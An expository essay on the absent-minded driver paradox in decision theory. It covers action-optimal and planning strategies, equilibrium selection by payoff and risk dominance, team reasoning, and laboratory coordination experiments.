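At the first intersection, exiting pays 1. Continuing pays 2q, since the driver gets 2 if he also continues at the second intersection and nothing if he exits there. The gain is 2q − 1. At the second intersection, continuing pays 2 and exiting pays 0, so the gain is 2. With weights of 1 and q, the total is

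(2q − 1) + 2q = 4q − 1.

This is negative at q = 0, zero at q = 1/4 and positive at q = 1, so all three are action-optimal.

| Probability of continuing | Planning payoff | Intersection payoff, with frequency beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

This time "always continue" is the best strategy by either measure. A driver who always continues considers the two intersections equally likely, so exiting now would give him an average of 0.5 instead of a certain 2.

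The randomized strategy, which continues with probability 1/4, is again the worst of the three. A driver who follows it assigns probability 4/5 to being at the first intersection, and his expected payoff is 0.8 whether he exits or continues.

This road differs from the original in how the driver's choices affect each other. On the original road, the total of 4 − 6q falls as q rises, so the more often he continues elsewhere, the less reason he has to continue here. His reasons to continue and to exit balance at a single value of q. On the new road, the total of 4q − 1 rises with q, so the more often he continues elsewhere, the more reason he has to continue here. Always continuing therefore gives him a reason to keep continuing, and always exiting gives him a reason to keep exiting. On the road with three exits, the total rises until q = 11/30 and then falls. This is why it has one stable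 strategy at an extreme, like the new road, and another at a value in between, like the original.

In the example of the passenger with the lottery tickets, the choices don't affect each other. As Aumann and colleagues note, a ticket priced at $30 is worth buying at either intersection whether or not he buys one at the other. Buying every time is therefore the only action-optimal strategy.

For any road with two exits, one can work out exactly when this multiplicity arises. Let the exits pay A and B, and let driving past both pay C. The weighted total is then

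(B − A) + 2(C − B)q.

There are three action-optimal strategies if A is greater than B and C is greater than the average of A and B. The original road fails the first condition because the second exit is better than the first. C does not have to be greater than A. If the payoff for driving past both exits on the new road were 0.8 instead of 2, "always continue" would still be action-optimal, though it would be worth less than "always exit". The driver could then be stuck with either strategy, and knowing that he always continues would not tell him whether he has the better one.

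A randomized strategy that is the worst in its neighbourhood also appears whenever the planning payoff has two separate peaks with lower values between them, because the payoff must reach a lowest point there, where its slope is zero. The values 7/30 and 1/4 are both of this kind. The agent with the letters has a comparable strategy. With payoffs of 2 for R followed by r, 1 for L followed by l, and 0 otherwise, the agent could play R with probability 1/3 and then r with probability 1/3. It can't gain by changing either probability alone, but the strategy is worth only 2/3, less than either of the stable strategies without randomization. The agent would do better if it raised both probabilities together or lowered both together.

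With only two exits, the same action-optimal strategy is best by both the planning payoff and the intersection payoff. A driver who always exits, or always continues, gets the same result on every trip, so the two payoffs are equal for him. If a strategy in between is also action-optimal, exiting and continuing are equally good for a driver who follows it. Exiting gives him a weighted average of A and B, which is less than A, and continuing gives him an average that is less than C. His strategy is therefore the worst of the three by the intersection payoff. It is also the worst by the planning payoff, which is at its minimum there. Different action-optimal strategies can be best by the two payoffs only if the road has at least three exits, like the one with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2.

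On the smaller road, always continuing is unambiguously better than always exiting. A driver who always exits can calculate, in the bar or at an intersection, that always continuing is worth 2, twice what he gets now. But he is certain that he is at the first intersection and takes for granted that he will exit at the second, so if he continues now, he expects 0 instead of 1. To get 2 he would have to continue at both intersections, and he is only at one of them.

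## The argument that the driver cannot choose the equilibrium, and the first replies

Aumann and colleagues argue that, because the driver makes only one choice at an intersection, he should choose among the stable strategies before he leaves the bar if there are several. On the road, they say, he should follow the strategy he chose, even if another stable one then seems to be worth more.

### The argument in steps

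1. At an intersection, the driver determines only what he does there. He has to take what he does at the others as given.
2. He is therefore like one player in a game, and the action-optimal strategies are the equilibria in which all the players do the same thing.
3. A player in a game chooses an action. He cannot choose an equilibrium, because an equilibrium includes what the other players do.
4. When a game has several equilibria, something outside it settles which one the players follow, such as a custom or an earlier agreement.
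5. The driver has to coordinate with himself at other times, and because he is absent-minded, he can do this only before he starts.
6. The plan he makes at the start therefore settles which strategy he follows, so he should plan on the one with the highest planning payoff.

The fifth step is based on a sentence that Piccione and Rubinstein quote: because of the driver's absent-mindedness, "coordination can take place only before he starts out", at the planning stage. The mention of custom comes from dadadarren, who summarizes the argument as the claim that outside forces "such as customs and traditions" determine the equilibrium.

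The argument supports always exiting on the road with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2, even though tossing a coin every time has a higher intersection payoff. A driver who has planned always to exit would get 0 by continuing just once.

The plan can work without binding him, because it gives him an expectation about his other choices. If the plan is action-optimal, that expectation leaves him with no reason to depart from it. A plan that is not action-optimal does give him a reason to depart. Suppose he had decided in the bar to continue with probability 0.4. The weighted total at that value is −7 + 44(0.4) − 60(0.16) = 1, which is positive, so at an intersection he would want to continue for certain. He would want the same at every intersection, so he could not expect to follow the plan at any of them.

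Aumann and colleagues accept that the argument also applies to inferior plans. If the driver, while in the bar, mistakenly chose one of the other stable strategies, he should carry it out. If he chose an unstable strategy or none, he will have "some hard thinking to do" at the intersection.

The driver cannot make a new agreement with himself on the way. Suppose that he is at the first intersection and decides to continue from now on. If he remembered this decision at the second intersection, he would know that he had already passed one, which the problem rules out. If he forgot it, it could not guide him there. He can remember the plan he made at the bar, because he cannot infer from it where he is.

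This is a good reason to give the planning stage a special role, but it assumes that a decision can affect the driver later only if he remembers making it. In the computer test that Piccione and Rubinstein proposed, he can install a program that takes over at this intersection and every later one, and the program would still run after he forgot installing it.

### Focal points and conventions

The view that something outside a game selects the equilibrium is familiar from work on coordination. When two people want to find each other in a city, each possible meeting place is an equilibrium. If all the places are equally good, the payoffs give them no reason to choose one over another.

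In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York City they would go to meet someone if the two of them had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he also asked them to choose a time, nearly everyone said noon. Schelling called such choices focal points. Each person chooses the place that stands out because they expect it to stand out to the other person too.

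The philosopher David Lewis developed this idea in *Convention* (1969). In his account, a convention is a regularity in how people behave when they repeatedly face the same coordination problem. Everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. For example, drivers in France keep to the right because other drivers there do, though keeping to the left would work just as well if everyone did it. Lewis thought people could arrive at matching expectations by explicit agreement, by following a precedent, or by choosing an option that stands out.

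The driver's plan resembles an explicit agreement, and his habits on earlier trips could serve as a precedent if he remembers those trips. But Schelling's subjects coordinated without an agreement or any messages, and the driver has an advantage over them because he knows that he will reason the same way at every intersection, whereas they had to guess how a stranger would think. So it isn't obvious that he can coordinate only before he starts. The fifth step is convincing if coordination requires an agreement that he remembers, but much less convincing if he can coordinate by reaching the same conclusion twice. The objection that dadadarren raised in 2021 is based on this weakness.

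In another respect, the driver is worse off than two people would be, because he cannot use the many conventions that give people different roles. One of Lewis's examples is a telephone call that is cut off. One person has to call back while the other waits, and the convention that the original caller calls back works because both know who that was. The driver on the original road would get 4 on every trip if he continued at the first intersection and exited at the second, but he never knows which intersection he is at, so he can only use conventions that prescribe the same probability of continuing at both.

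### With a plan, with a forgotten plan, and with none

The argument relies on the driver's knowledge of his own plan, but information sets don't specify how much he knows about it. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Joseph Halpern recognized this gap in his reply and suggested a richer model, in which one can state what an agent knows about the strategy it is using. How much the driver knows about his plan matters on the smaller road, where the payoffs are 1 and 0 at the exits and 2 for driving past both.

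**If the driver remembers his plan**, the argument gives a definite answer. If he planned always to continue, he expects to continue at the other intersection, so he should continue here, and he gets 2. If he mistakenly planned always to exit, he should exit, and he gets 1, so remembering the plan keeps him in the worse equilibrium.

This case is most natural if the agent is an organization, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein took from Isbell. The head office issues instructions to its employees. An employee who later notices that different instructions would have been better cannot change a colleague's instructions, and acting alone on the better ones could make things worse.

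**The driver can work out the forgotten plan again.** In a 2009 post on LessWrong, Wei Dai asked why Aumann and colleagues had argued for action-optimality when the driver could remember the best plan or recompute it at every intersection. Wei Dai preferred updateless decision theory, a rule that in problems like this one amounts to following the best plan. Aumann and colleagues also write that "one should do what one planned to do," so the two sides agree about what the driver should do.

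Wei Dai and someone who accepts the six steps would disagree about why recomputing the plan helps. Someone who accepts the steps treats the calculation as evidence about the past. The driver works out which plan he must have made and infers from it what to expect at the other intersections, so he has to believe that he made a plan and made it correctly. On Wei Dai's view, the driver needs no such belief, because he has reason to follow the best plan whether or not he ever adopted it.

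A driver who recomputes his plan can benefit from having forgotten it. Suppose he mistakenly planned in the bar always to exit. If he remembers this plan, he should exit according to the argument, and he gets 1. If he has forgotten it and calculates correctly on the road, he will wrongly conclude that he planned always to continue. He will reach the same conclusion at both intersections and get 2.

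Recomputing is less reliable when two plans are equally good. Suppose that driving past both exits pays 1 instead of 2. The planning payoff is then 1 − p + p², so always exiting and always continuing are both worth 1, and both are action-optimal. A driver who remembers which one he chose gets 1, but a driver who has forgotten can work out only that it was one of the two. If he tosses a fair coin at each intersection, his average payoff is 0.75, the lowest that any strategy gives. He would do better with any rule for breaking ties that he used every time, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

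The driver may find himself on the highway with a map but no plan. On the original road this causes no difficulty, because continuing with probability 2/3 is the only action-optimal strategy. On the smaller road, he should exit if he expects to exit at the other intersection and continue if he expects to continue there, so the argument leaves the outcome open. His expectation is supposed to come from something outside the problem, which may be missing if he never made a plan.

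The driver could ask what he would have planned if he had stopped at the bar. He would give the same answer at both intersections, so always continuing could serve as a focal point. But none of the six steps requires him to reason this way. If he started out expecting to exit, he would exit at the first intersection, and his expectation would be correct.

Most people would probably find it strange to exit on this road. Deck and Sarangi (2006) relied on a similar judgment when they designed the experiment in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*. They showed students maps of roads with two exits while distracting them with a letter-matching task. Each map appeared twice, and the student's first response applied to the first exit and the second response to the second exit. The students could choose a single plan for both exits only in a later phase.

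On one of the maps, the exits paid $4 and $2 and the end of the road paid $5. Deck and Sarangi called staying on the road a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever else happens, and used maps of this kind to check that the students understood the task. Yet always exiting is action-optimal here as well. A driver who expects to leave at the second exit would get $4 by leaving at the first and only $2 by continuing. Staying is best for a driver who chooses for both exits at once, or who trusts himself to stay at the second. Aumann and colleagues argue that the driver cannot choose for both exits at once, and on their argument a driver without a plan has no grounds for trusting himself to stay at the second.

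### What the 1997 replies let the driver control

Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies by whether they include a planning stage and whether they let the driver at an intersection control what he will do later. Aumann and colleagues include a planning stage but don't let the driver control his later actions. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, allows neither. Battigalli and Halpern include a planning stage but let the driver revise more than his present action in certain circumstances.

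| Approach | Planning stage | What the driver controls at an intersection | Probability of continuing on the original road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time consistency, as defined by Piccione and Rubinstein | Yes | This choice and all later ones | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | This choice | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | This choice, and choices at information sets that the plan could not have led to | 2/3 |
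| Halpern | Yes | The whole strategy, but only at the first intersection | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | No | This choice | 2/3 |

The assumptions about control matter more when there are several stable strategies. Suppose a driver on the smaller road always exits, but his decision at an intersection also covers any later one. He is sure he is at the first intersection, so he can switch to always continuing and get 2 instead of 1. Always continuing is then the only strategy he would not want to revise, and he can reach it without a custom or earlier agreement.

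Control over later choices doesn't always remove the problem. On the road with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2, two strategies are time consistent. One is to always exit, and the other is to continue with a probability of about 0.41, which has a planning payoff of only 6.45. A driver following the second strategy cannot undo the choices he may already have made. He may be at the third intersection, where exiting would get him 22, but he may also be at the second, where it would get him nothing.

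Aumann and colleagues had conceded that the driver's present choice could affect his other choice in some imaginable situations, but they complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had not produced an explicit scenario with a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein compared this to asking for an explicit barber who shaves exactly those who don't shave themselves. If a scenario only has to describe how the driver reasons, they had already given one. If his reasoning has to follow from assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour, no scenario could contain a paradox.

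Piccione and Rubinstein had a more practical objection to Battigalli's restriction on sending new instructions to a later self. They agreed that it made sense for a team whose members have trouble communicating, but pointed out that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. For example, an officer at the front might be able to signal the artillery whether to fire even if he cannot describe the enemy's position. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember what he concluded from it.

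The same objection applies to the fifth step of the argument about coordination. The driver forgets where he has been, but it doesn't follow that he must also lose every decision he makes on the way. He must not remember making the new decision, though, so it would have to replace the old one without leaving a trace. A computer program could do this easily, but it is harder to imagine a person doing so.

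In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) doubted that there is one true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall perceives its situation. He also described the approach that leads to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein cite Lipman and the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote a note on the subject in 1996, for arguments that a strategy other than the best plan can be reasonable. They endorse Binmore's view that the right approach will remain mysterious "until we have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study."

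Such a model would at least distinguish the three drivers on the smaller road. It would specify whether the agent stores its plan, recomputes it or starts from nothing, and whether a change made at one intersection persists at the next. One could then work out which strategy the agent follows, instead of asking in general what an absent-minded agent can choose.

### Gilboa's two agents

Gilboa attributed the paradox to Piccione and Rubinstein's model, which he thought violated some of the basic, often implicit, assumptions of classical decision theory. He held that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no path passes through the same information set twice, and that this follows from the classical theory.

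His game with two agents, who are equally likely to act first, follows this rule because each of them makes at most one choice. Both receive whatever the trip pays, which on average is:

| | Agent B exits | Agent B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A exits** | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent A continues** | 2 | 1 |

If A continues with probability p and B with probability r, the expected payoff is 2p + 2r − 3pr. It rises with p when r is below 2/3 and falls when r is above 2/3. There is therefore one symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents continue with probability 2/3, and two asymmetric ones, in which one agent always continues and the other always exits.

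Two real people could agree in advance that A will exit and B will continue, and both would be better off than with the symmetric equilibrium. They might also arrive at such an arrangement through experience. Deck and Sarangi report that Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Gilboa's version in the laboratory in 2002. Subjects paired at random came close to the symmetric equilibrium. When the same two subjects played together repeatedly, they settled into a pattern where one exited and the other continued.

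The fixed pairs had a shared history that could serve as a precedent, and each player could keep a separate role. This supports the idea that something outside a single game can select the equilibrium, but it is weaker evidence about the driver, who has no partner and no separate roles. Subjects in this experiment also take risks with someone else's money, and Deck and Sarangi note that people may like to leave a decision to the other player.

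Besides objecting to the additional equilibria, Piccione and Rubinstein argued that Gilboa's formulation avoids the puzzle instead of solving it, because it assumes from the start that the driver cannot control his later choice. They also doubted that anyone would think of the trip as involving two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's choice as given.

Lipman was more sympathetic. He thought that Gilboa's argument was essentially the same as that of Aumann and colleagues, and that Gilboa's version clearly resolved a puzzle raised by Adam Grove and Halpern. They had noticed that the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at more once he reaches an intersection, even though he was certain that he would reach one. With two agents, the increase is easy to explain. If both continue with probability 2/3, each agent has a 5/6 chance of being called on to act.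 He is not called on only when the other agent has already taken the first exit, which gives a payoff of 0. Being called on rules out that case, so it raises his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1.6.

The equivalence is close when one considers only the symmetric equilibria, but Gilboa's agents have no planning stage. If there are several symmetric equilibria, they have no set occasion on which to choose among them. On the smaller road, the two-agent version looks like this:

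| | Agent B exits | Agent B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A exits** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Agent A continues** | 0.5 | 2 |

The game has three equilibria: both agents exit, both continue, or each continues with probability 1/4. These are the three action-optimal strategies of the single driver. The agents no longer gain by taking different roles, and they have the same interests. Both would prefer the equilibrium in which both continue, but each should continue only if he thinks the other will do so with probability at least 1/4.

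## Do players settle on the best equilibrium? Theory and experiments

Gilboa's two agents on the smaller road have the same interests and know all the payoffs. Each gets 2 if both continue but only 1 if both exit. If two strangers in this position can settle on the best equilibrium without a custom or an agreement, a single driver can presumably do it too, with or without a plan. But game theorists have found it hard to explain why the strangers would both continue, and in laboratory games people sometimes reach the best equilibrium and sometimes end up in the worst.

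### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to identify a single solution for every game. They relied mainly on two criteria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance also depends on what a player stands to lose if he is wrong about what the others will do.

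The criteria can conflict in the stag hunt, a game based on an example of Rousseau's. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, but either of them can catch rabbits alone. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, give the version that Harsanyi and Selten discussed at length. Each hunter's payoff is:

| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts rabbits |
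|---|---|---|
| **He hunts the stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **He hunts rabbits** | 8 | 7 |

Neither hunter gains by switching alone if both hunt the stag or both hunt rabbits. Both hunting the stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but it requires a lot of trust. If the other hunter goes after the stag with probability x, hunting the stag is worth 9x and hunting rabbits is worth 8x + 7(1−x) = 7 + x. The stag is the better choice only if x is greater than 7/8.

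An equilibrium's risk dominance depends on how much each player would lose by switching alone. The two losses are multiplied, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who deserts the stag hunt loses 1, and a hunter who gives up rabbits to chase a stag alone loses 7. The products are 1 and 49, so hunting rabbits is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is also the one with the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Here he would expect 7.5 from rabbits and 4.5 from the stag.

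Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so in their theory both hunters go after the stag. According to Pulford and colleagues, Harsanyi reconsidered the stag hunt some years later and dropped the principle because it doesn't give the players a reason for their choice.

Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that if the hunters talk beforehand and agree to hunt the stag, the agreement does not enforce itself, even though neither gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps it. A hunter who secretly intends to hunt rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if he doesn't. He therefore wants the other to hunt the stag, and he will agree to the plan whatever he intends to do himself. Since both hunters would agree in any case, the agreement gives neither of them any information about what the other will do.

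The argument depends on the difference between 8 and 7. If hunting rabbits gave the same payoff whatever the other hunter did, nobody would gain by a false promise. In *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that Clark, Kay and Sefton compared both kinds of game in 2001 and found evidence for Aumann's conjecture.

The two agents on the smaller road both receive whatever the trip pays, so, unlike the hunters, neither can protect himself by playing safe while the other takes the loss. Either agent would lose 1.5 by leaving the equilibrium in which both continue, but only 0.5 by leaving the one in which both exit, so continuing is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

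The criteria select the same equilibrium on every road with two exits where always exiting and always continuing are both stable and have different payoffs. If the agents choose differently, each gets the average of the two exit payoffs, so an agent loses more by deviating from the equilibrium with the higher payoff. Aumann's doubt about agreements doesn't apply either. An agent on the smaller road who intends to exit gets 1 if the other exits and 0.5 if the other continues, so he has no reason to pretend that he will continue.

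### The Hi-Lo game

Even when the two criteria agree, it is hard to say why the players should follow them. Game theorists illustrate this with the Hi-Lo game. Two players separately choose H or L. Each gets 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L, and nothing if they choose differently. Pulford and colleagues give the example of two software companies that want their applications to work together and have to choose between two technical standards, one of which is twice as good for both companies.

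Nearly everyone chooses H. Pulford and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 96% of players coordinated on it. Yet this choice doesn't follow from the usual assumptions of game theory, which are that both players know the game, that both want to maximize their own payoffs, and that all of this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Each player has a reason to choose H only if they have a reason to expect the other to choose it. But the other player's choice depends on the same kind of expectation, so neither ever reaches a reason that doesn't depend on another expectation. The same reasoning supports L if they start by expecting L.

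The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that players need more than the fact that H stands out, like the information booth in Schelling's experiment, to have a reason to choose it. Both players may notice that H is better for both of them, but one player's choosing H does not make the other choose it. He still needs a reason to expect the other to act on what they have both noticed, and whether he has one is the original question.

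Harsanyi and Selten avoided the question by treating the choice of a payoff-dominant equilibrium as part of being rational. Pulford and colleagues object that this describes what players do without explaining it. Risk dominance does not explain it either. H is the better choice unless the other player chooses L with probability above 2/3, but that alone is no reason to think the probability is lower.

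Some theorists have tried to explain the choice of H by supposing that people reason to different depths. A player who expects the other to choose at random gets 1 on average from H and 0.5 from L, so he chooses H. A player who expects the other to reason in this way also chooses H, and so does anyone who reasons more deeply. This may describe many people, but each player has to assume that the other reasons less deeply than he does, and the driver can't assume this about himself at another intersection. The explanation also fails for the stag hunt in the table, because there the best response to a random choice is to hunt rabbits.

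Pulford and colleagues prefer strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which each player chooses as though the other would foresee the choice and make the best reply. The other would then answer H with H, for a payoff of 2, and L with L, for a payoff of 1, so both players choose H. By the same reasoning, both hunters go after the stag. The players don't have to believe that anyone can foresee their choices; they only use the idea to simplify the problem. In two experiments with larger games, Pulford and colleagues found evidence that people reason this way, although they tended to use other criteria when this reasoning led to small payoffs. I find this more convincing as psychology than as a justification, because a player who doesn't believe the other will foresee his choice has no obvious reason to choose as though the other would.

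### Team reasoning

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that players in games like Hi-Lo engage in team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the other player will probably do?" Of the four possible combinations of choices, both choosing H is clearly the best, so each player does his part by choosing H. This reasoning avoids the regress because it doesn't start from an expectation about the other player.

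Pulford and colleagues describe team reasoning as replacing individual payoffs with collective ones, such as the sum of what the players get. That replacement alone does not solve Hi-Lo. If each player separately tries to maximize the sum, two choices of H are worth 4 and two choices of L are worth 2, but each player still needs to know what the other will choose. Players solve the problem by evaluating combinations of actions instead of single actions.

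The philosopher Natalie Gold has applied team reasoning to self-control, including in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* (2018). For example, someone who wants to give up smoking may find at every moment that one more cigarette is worth having. If she thinks of herself at different times as a team, she can ask which course of action would be best for her over the whole period and then do her present part in it.

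The absent-minded driver could reason in the same way. He would compare the combinations of choices he can carry out, which are those with the same probability of continuing at every intersection. He would decide always to continue on the smaller road and always to exit on the road with payoffs of 7, 0, 22 and 2. These are also the best plans he could make in the bar, because he would be solving the same problem there.

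According to Pulford and colleagues, the main problem with team reasoning is that it abandons methodological individualism, the principle that decision makers choose what is best for themselves given their own preferences. This is a serious problem for the hunters, because a hunter who reasons as a member of a team gets nothing if the other goes after rabbits. It is less serious for the driver, who has the same preferences at every intersection.

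A version of the objection still applies to a driver who uses team reasoning. He can accept the view of Aumann and colleagues that at an intersection he determines only what he does there, but he chooses that action by evaluating a combination that includes other actions. If he continues at the first intersection of the smaller road and then, for whatever reason, exits at the second, he gets 0 instead of 1. So he seems to need a reason to expect that he will also use team reasoning at the other intersection, and team reasoning was supposed to make that kind of expectation unnecessary. Its defenders can reply that doing one's part in the best combination is a basic rule of rationality and needs no further support. But someone who wasn't satisfied when Harsanyi and Selten said this about payoff dominance may not be satisfied here either.

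### Groups that fell to the worst equilibrium

If rational people always chose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, they should have done so in an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. One can think of the number as the effort someone puts into a joint project that is only as good as its weakest part. In dollars, each person received

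0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

If everyone chose 7, each person earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. When everyone chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing only their own choice, because each step up costs 10 cents and earns nothing, while each step down saves 10 cents but loses 20. The game therefore has seven equilibria in pure strategies, and everyone prefers the one in which all choose 7.

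The groups played ten rounds and learned the lowest number after each. Crawford (1997) reports in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that 31% of the first choices were 7 and only 2% were 1. But one cautious person was enough to waste everyone else's effort, and the others then lowered their numbers. Play soon reached the worst of the seven equilibria. Devetag and Ortmann list several later experiments, some with groups as small as six, that produced the same decline.

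Choosing a high number requires more trust in a large group than with a single partner. Going one step higher costs 10 cents for certain and brings in 20 cents if everyone else goes at least that high, so it raises expected earnings only if the probability that they do is above one half. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, each of the other 14 would have to go that high with a probability of about 95%. With a single partner, the threshold is 50%.

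Pairs did better, reaching the best equilibrium, but only when the same two people played together repeatedly. When people changed partners every round, their choices showed little or no trend in either direction. Devetag and Ortmann describe a similar difference in a stag hunt that Clark and Sefton ran in 2001. In the first round, people chose the stag 60% of the time when they knew they would keep the same partner, and 30% of the time when they knew they would not. People who keep the same partner can accept a loss in the first round if it shows their partner what they intend to do.

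Groups did not always stay at the best equilibrium after reaching it. In some sessions, van Huyck and colleagues inserted rounds in which choosing a high number cost nothing, and the groups quickly reached the best equilibrium. When the cost returned, they fell back to the worst one. Roberto Weber had more success in 2005 by starting with very small groups and slowly adding people who knew the group's history. The larger groups could then keep up the efficient play.

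The same experimenters later found that an auction could let players communicate without words. In *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1993), groups of nine played a similar game in which payoffs depended on the group's median number instead of its lowest. In an earlier experiment with this game, all six groups had settled on an inefficient equilibrium. This time, 18 people bid for the nine places before each round. Crawford reports that in all eight groups the price rose so high that players could earn it back only in the best equilibrium, and that the groups converged to that equilibrium within three to five rounds. Anyone who paid so much presumably expected the others to choose 7, and everyone could infer this from the price.

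Ordinary messages can have the same effect. Devetag and Ortmann describe stag hunts that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran in 1992, in which players often failed to reach the best equilibrium when they couldn't communicate. The failures disappeared when both players could send a message first.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude from the whole literature that such failures are probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. One of their best examples is an experiment from 2000 in which Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had groups of eight play 75 stag hunts. The payoffs and action labels changed from round to round, so players couldn't just repeat a choice that had worked before. In the rounds where the safe choice was risk-dominant, players still chose the action for the payoff-dominant equilibrium 65% of the time at the beginning and about 90% at the end.

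Risk dominance does not describe people's first choices well. In the large groups of the 1990 experiments, it would have led everyone to choose 1, but almost nobody did in the first round. Costa-Gomes also found, in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, that payoff dominance fits people's choices in coordination games better than risk dominance does. People tend towards the best equilibrium, but in a large group this tendency isn't enough for them to settle on it.

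Separate people would often each pick the best equilibrium, but not reliably enough to refute Aumann and colleagues. Whether they do depends partly on things outside the payoffs, such as whether they can talk and whether they have played together before. This is roughly what one would expect from the argument about custom and agreement.

### Absent-minded drivers in the laboratory

None of these players was absent-minded. Three laboratory studies come closer to the driver's situation, though the experimenters were mostly interested in the original paradox rather than equilibrium selection.

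In *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, Huck and Müller (2000) tested Gilboa's game with pairs of people because they thought standard experimental methods could not make people absent-minded. The experiment tests selection among several equilibria, and the fixed pairs, who took opposite roles, reached a better one than the changing pairs. But a single driver cannot take opposite roles, so the experiment doesn't show what he would do if he had several stable strategies to choose from. It also doesn't compare plans with actions, because the experimenters did not ask for plans.

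Deck and Sarangi tried to make their 54 students forget by giving them only five seconds for each map and its letter-matching task. The distraction seems to have worked. In a later memory test, excluding the first and last maps, the students correctly recognized or rejected an average of 7.53 maps out of 14, compared with the 7 expected from guessing.

One of the maps had the driver's original payoffs with 1 added to each. On this map, 65% of the students left at the first exit, the worst result available, although the best plan would lead there only a third of the time. When the students later chose one action for both exits, most planned to stay on the road, and 54% of all the students planned to stay after having left at the first exit. This map has only one action-optimal strategy, so the comparison only tests whether plans and actions agree. It is an imperfect test of that, because students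 could randomize at each exit in the first phase but had to choose "exit" or "stay" for the whole road when planning. A student who followed the driver's best plan would therefore sometimes have appeared to depart from it.

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, removed this difficulty by letting people choose probabilities at both stages. The participants, 144 students in Jena, divided 100 imaginary balls between "exit" and "continue", and a computer then drew one. In the planning stage, the computer used the same mixture at both intersections. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among many others, and the participant chose a mixture each time. Half of the participants knew that the first appearance stood for the first intersection. For the other half, the computer decided at random which of the two choices applied at which intersection, so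 remembering the order of the maps would not have helped.

On ten of the maps, the second exit paid the most, as on the original road. One of these had the original payoffs multiplied by ten, so the best plan was to continue with a probability of about 67%. The figures below are averages. Each cell has two numbers, one from groups that had to guess where they were and one from groups that did not.

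| Which choice applied to which intersection | Planned probability of continuing | Probability at the intersections |
|---|---|---|
| In order of appearance | 78% and 77% | 44% and 53% |
| At random | 74% and 80% | 69% and 76% |

Over all ten maps, the probability of continuing at the intersections was on average 69% of the planned probability when the order was fixed and 85% when it was random. People therefore exited more often than they had planned, as we would expect from Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. This may not support their reasoning, though, because Levati and colleagues found that participants tended to act as if they knew where they were. Those who guessed that they were at the second intersection exited more often, even when the computer had assigned the intersections at random and their guess was no better than chance.

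All ten of these maps have a single action-optimal strategy, so the comparison again concerns only plans and actions. But Levati and colleagues also used a few simple maps to check that people understood the task, and one of these has several action-optimal strategies. Its exits pay 20 and 10, and the end of the road pays 50. Always continuing is clearly best, but always exiting is also action-optimal, for the same reason as on Deck and Sarangi's map with payoffs of $4, $2 and $5. In the action stage, participants made the optimal choice of continuing for certain in 84% of their decisions, and the average probability of continuing was about 95%. On a map with payoffs of 10, 30 and 60, where always continuing is the only action-optimal strategy, the figures were 88% and 96%. Having another action-optimal strategy seems to have made little difference.

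The participants had planned for the same maps earlier in the session, so Aumann and colleagues could say that they were carrying out their plans. Deck and Sarangi put their planning phase last, which gives some evidence from people without a plan. Staying to the end pays the most on three of their maps, two of which have several action-optimal strategies. Over 40% of the students stayed at both exits on all three, compared with less than 2% expected from guessing.

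Neither result is a strong test of selection. On the map with payoffs of 20, 10 and 50, continuing is the better choice for anyone who trusts himself to continue elsewhere with a probability above only 1/8. A good experiment would need a road where the best stable strategy requires considerably more trust, and would compare people who had made a plan with people who had not.

### What carries over to a single driver

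The players whose groups slid towards 1 could all see which equilibrium was best, but they couldn't know whether every other member was careful and trusting enough to choose 7. The driver wants the same thing at every intersection and reasons in the same way, so if he concludes that he should continue, he can expect to reach that conclusion everywhere. Risk dominance matters because players doubt one another, and the driver has much less reason for such doubt.

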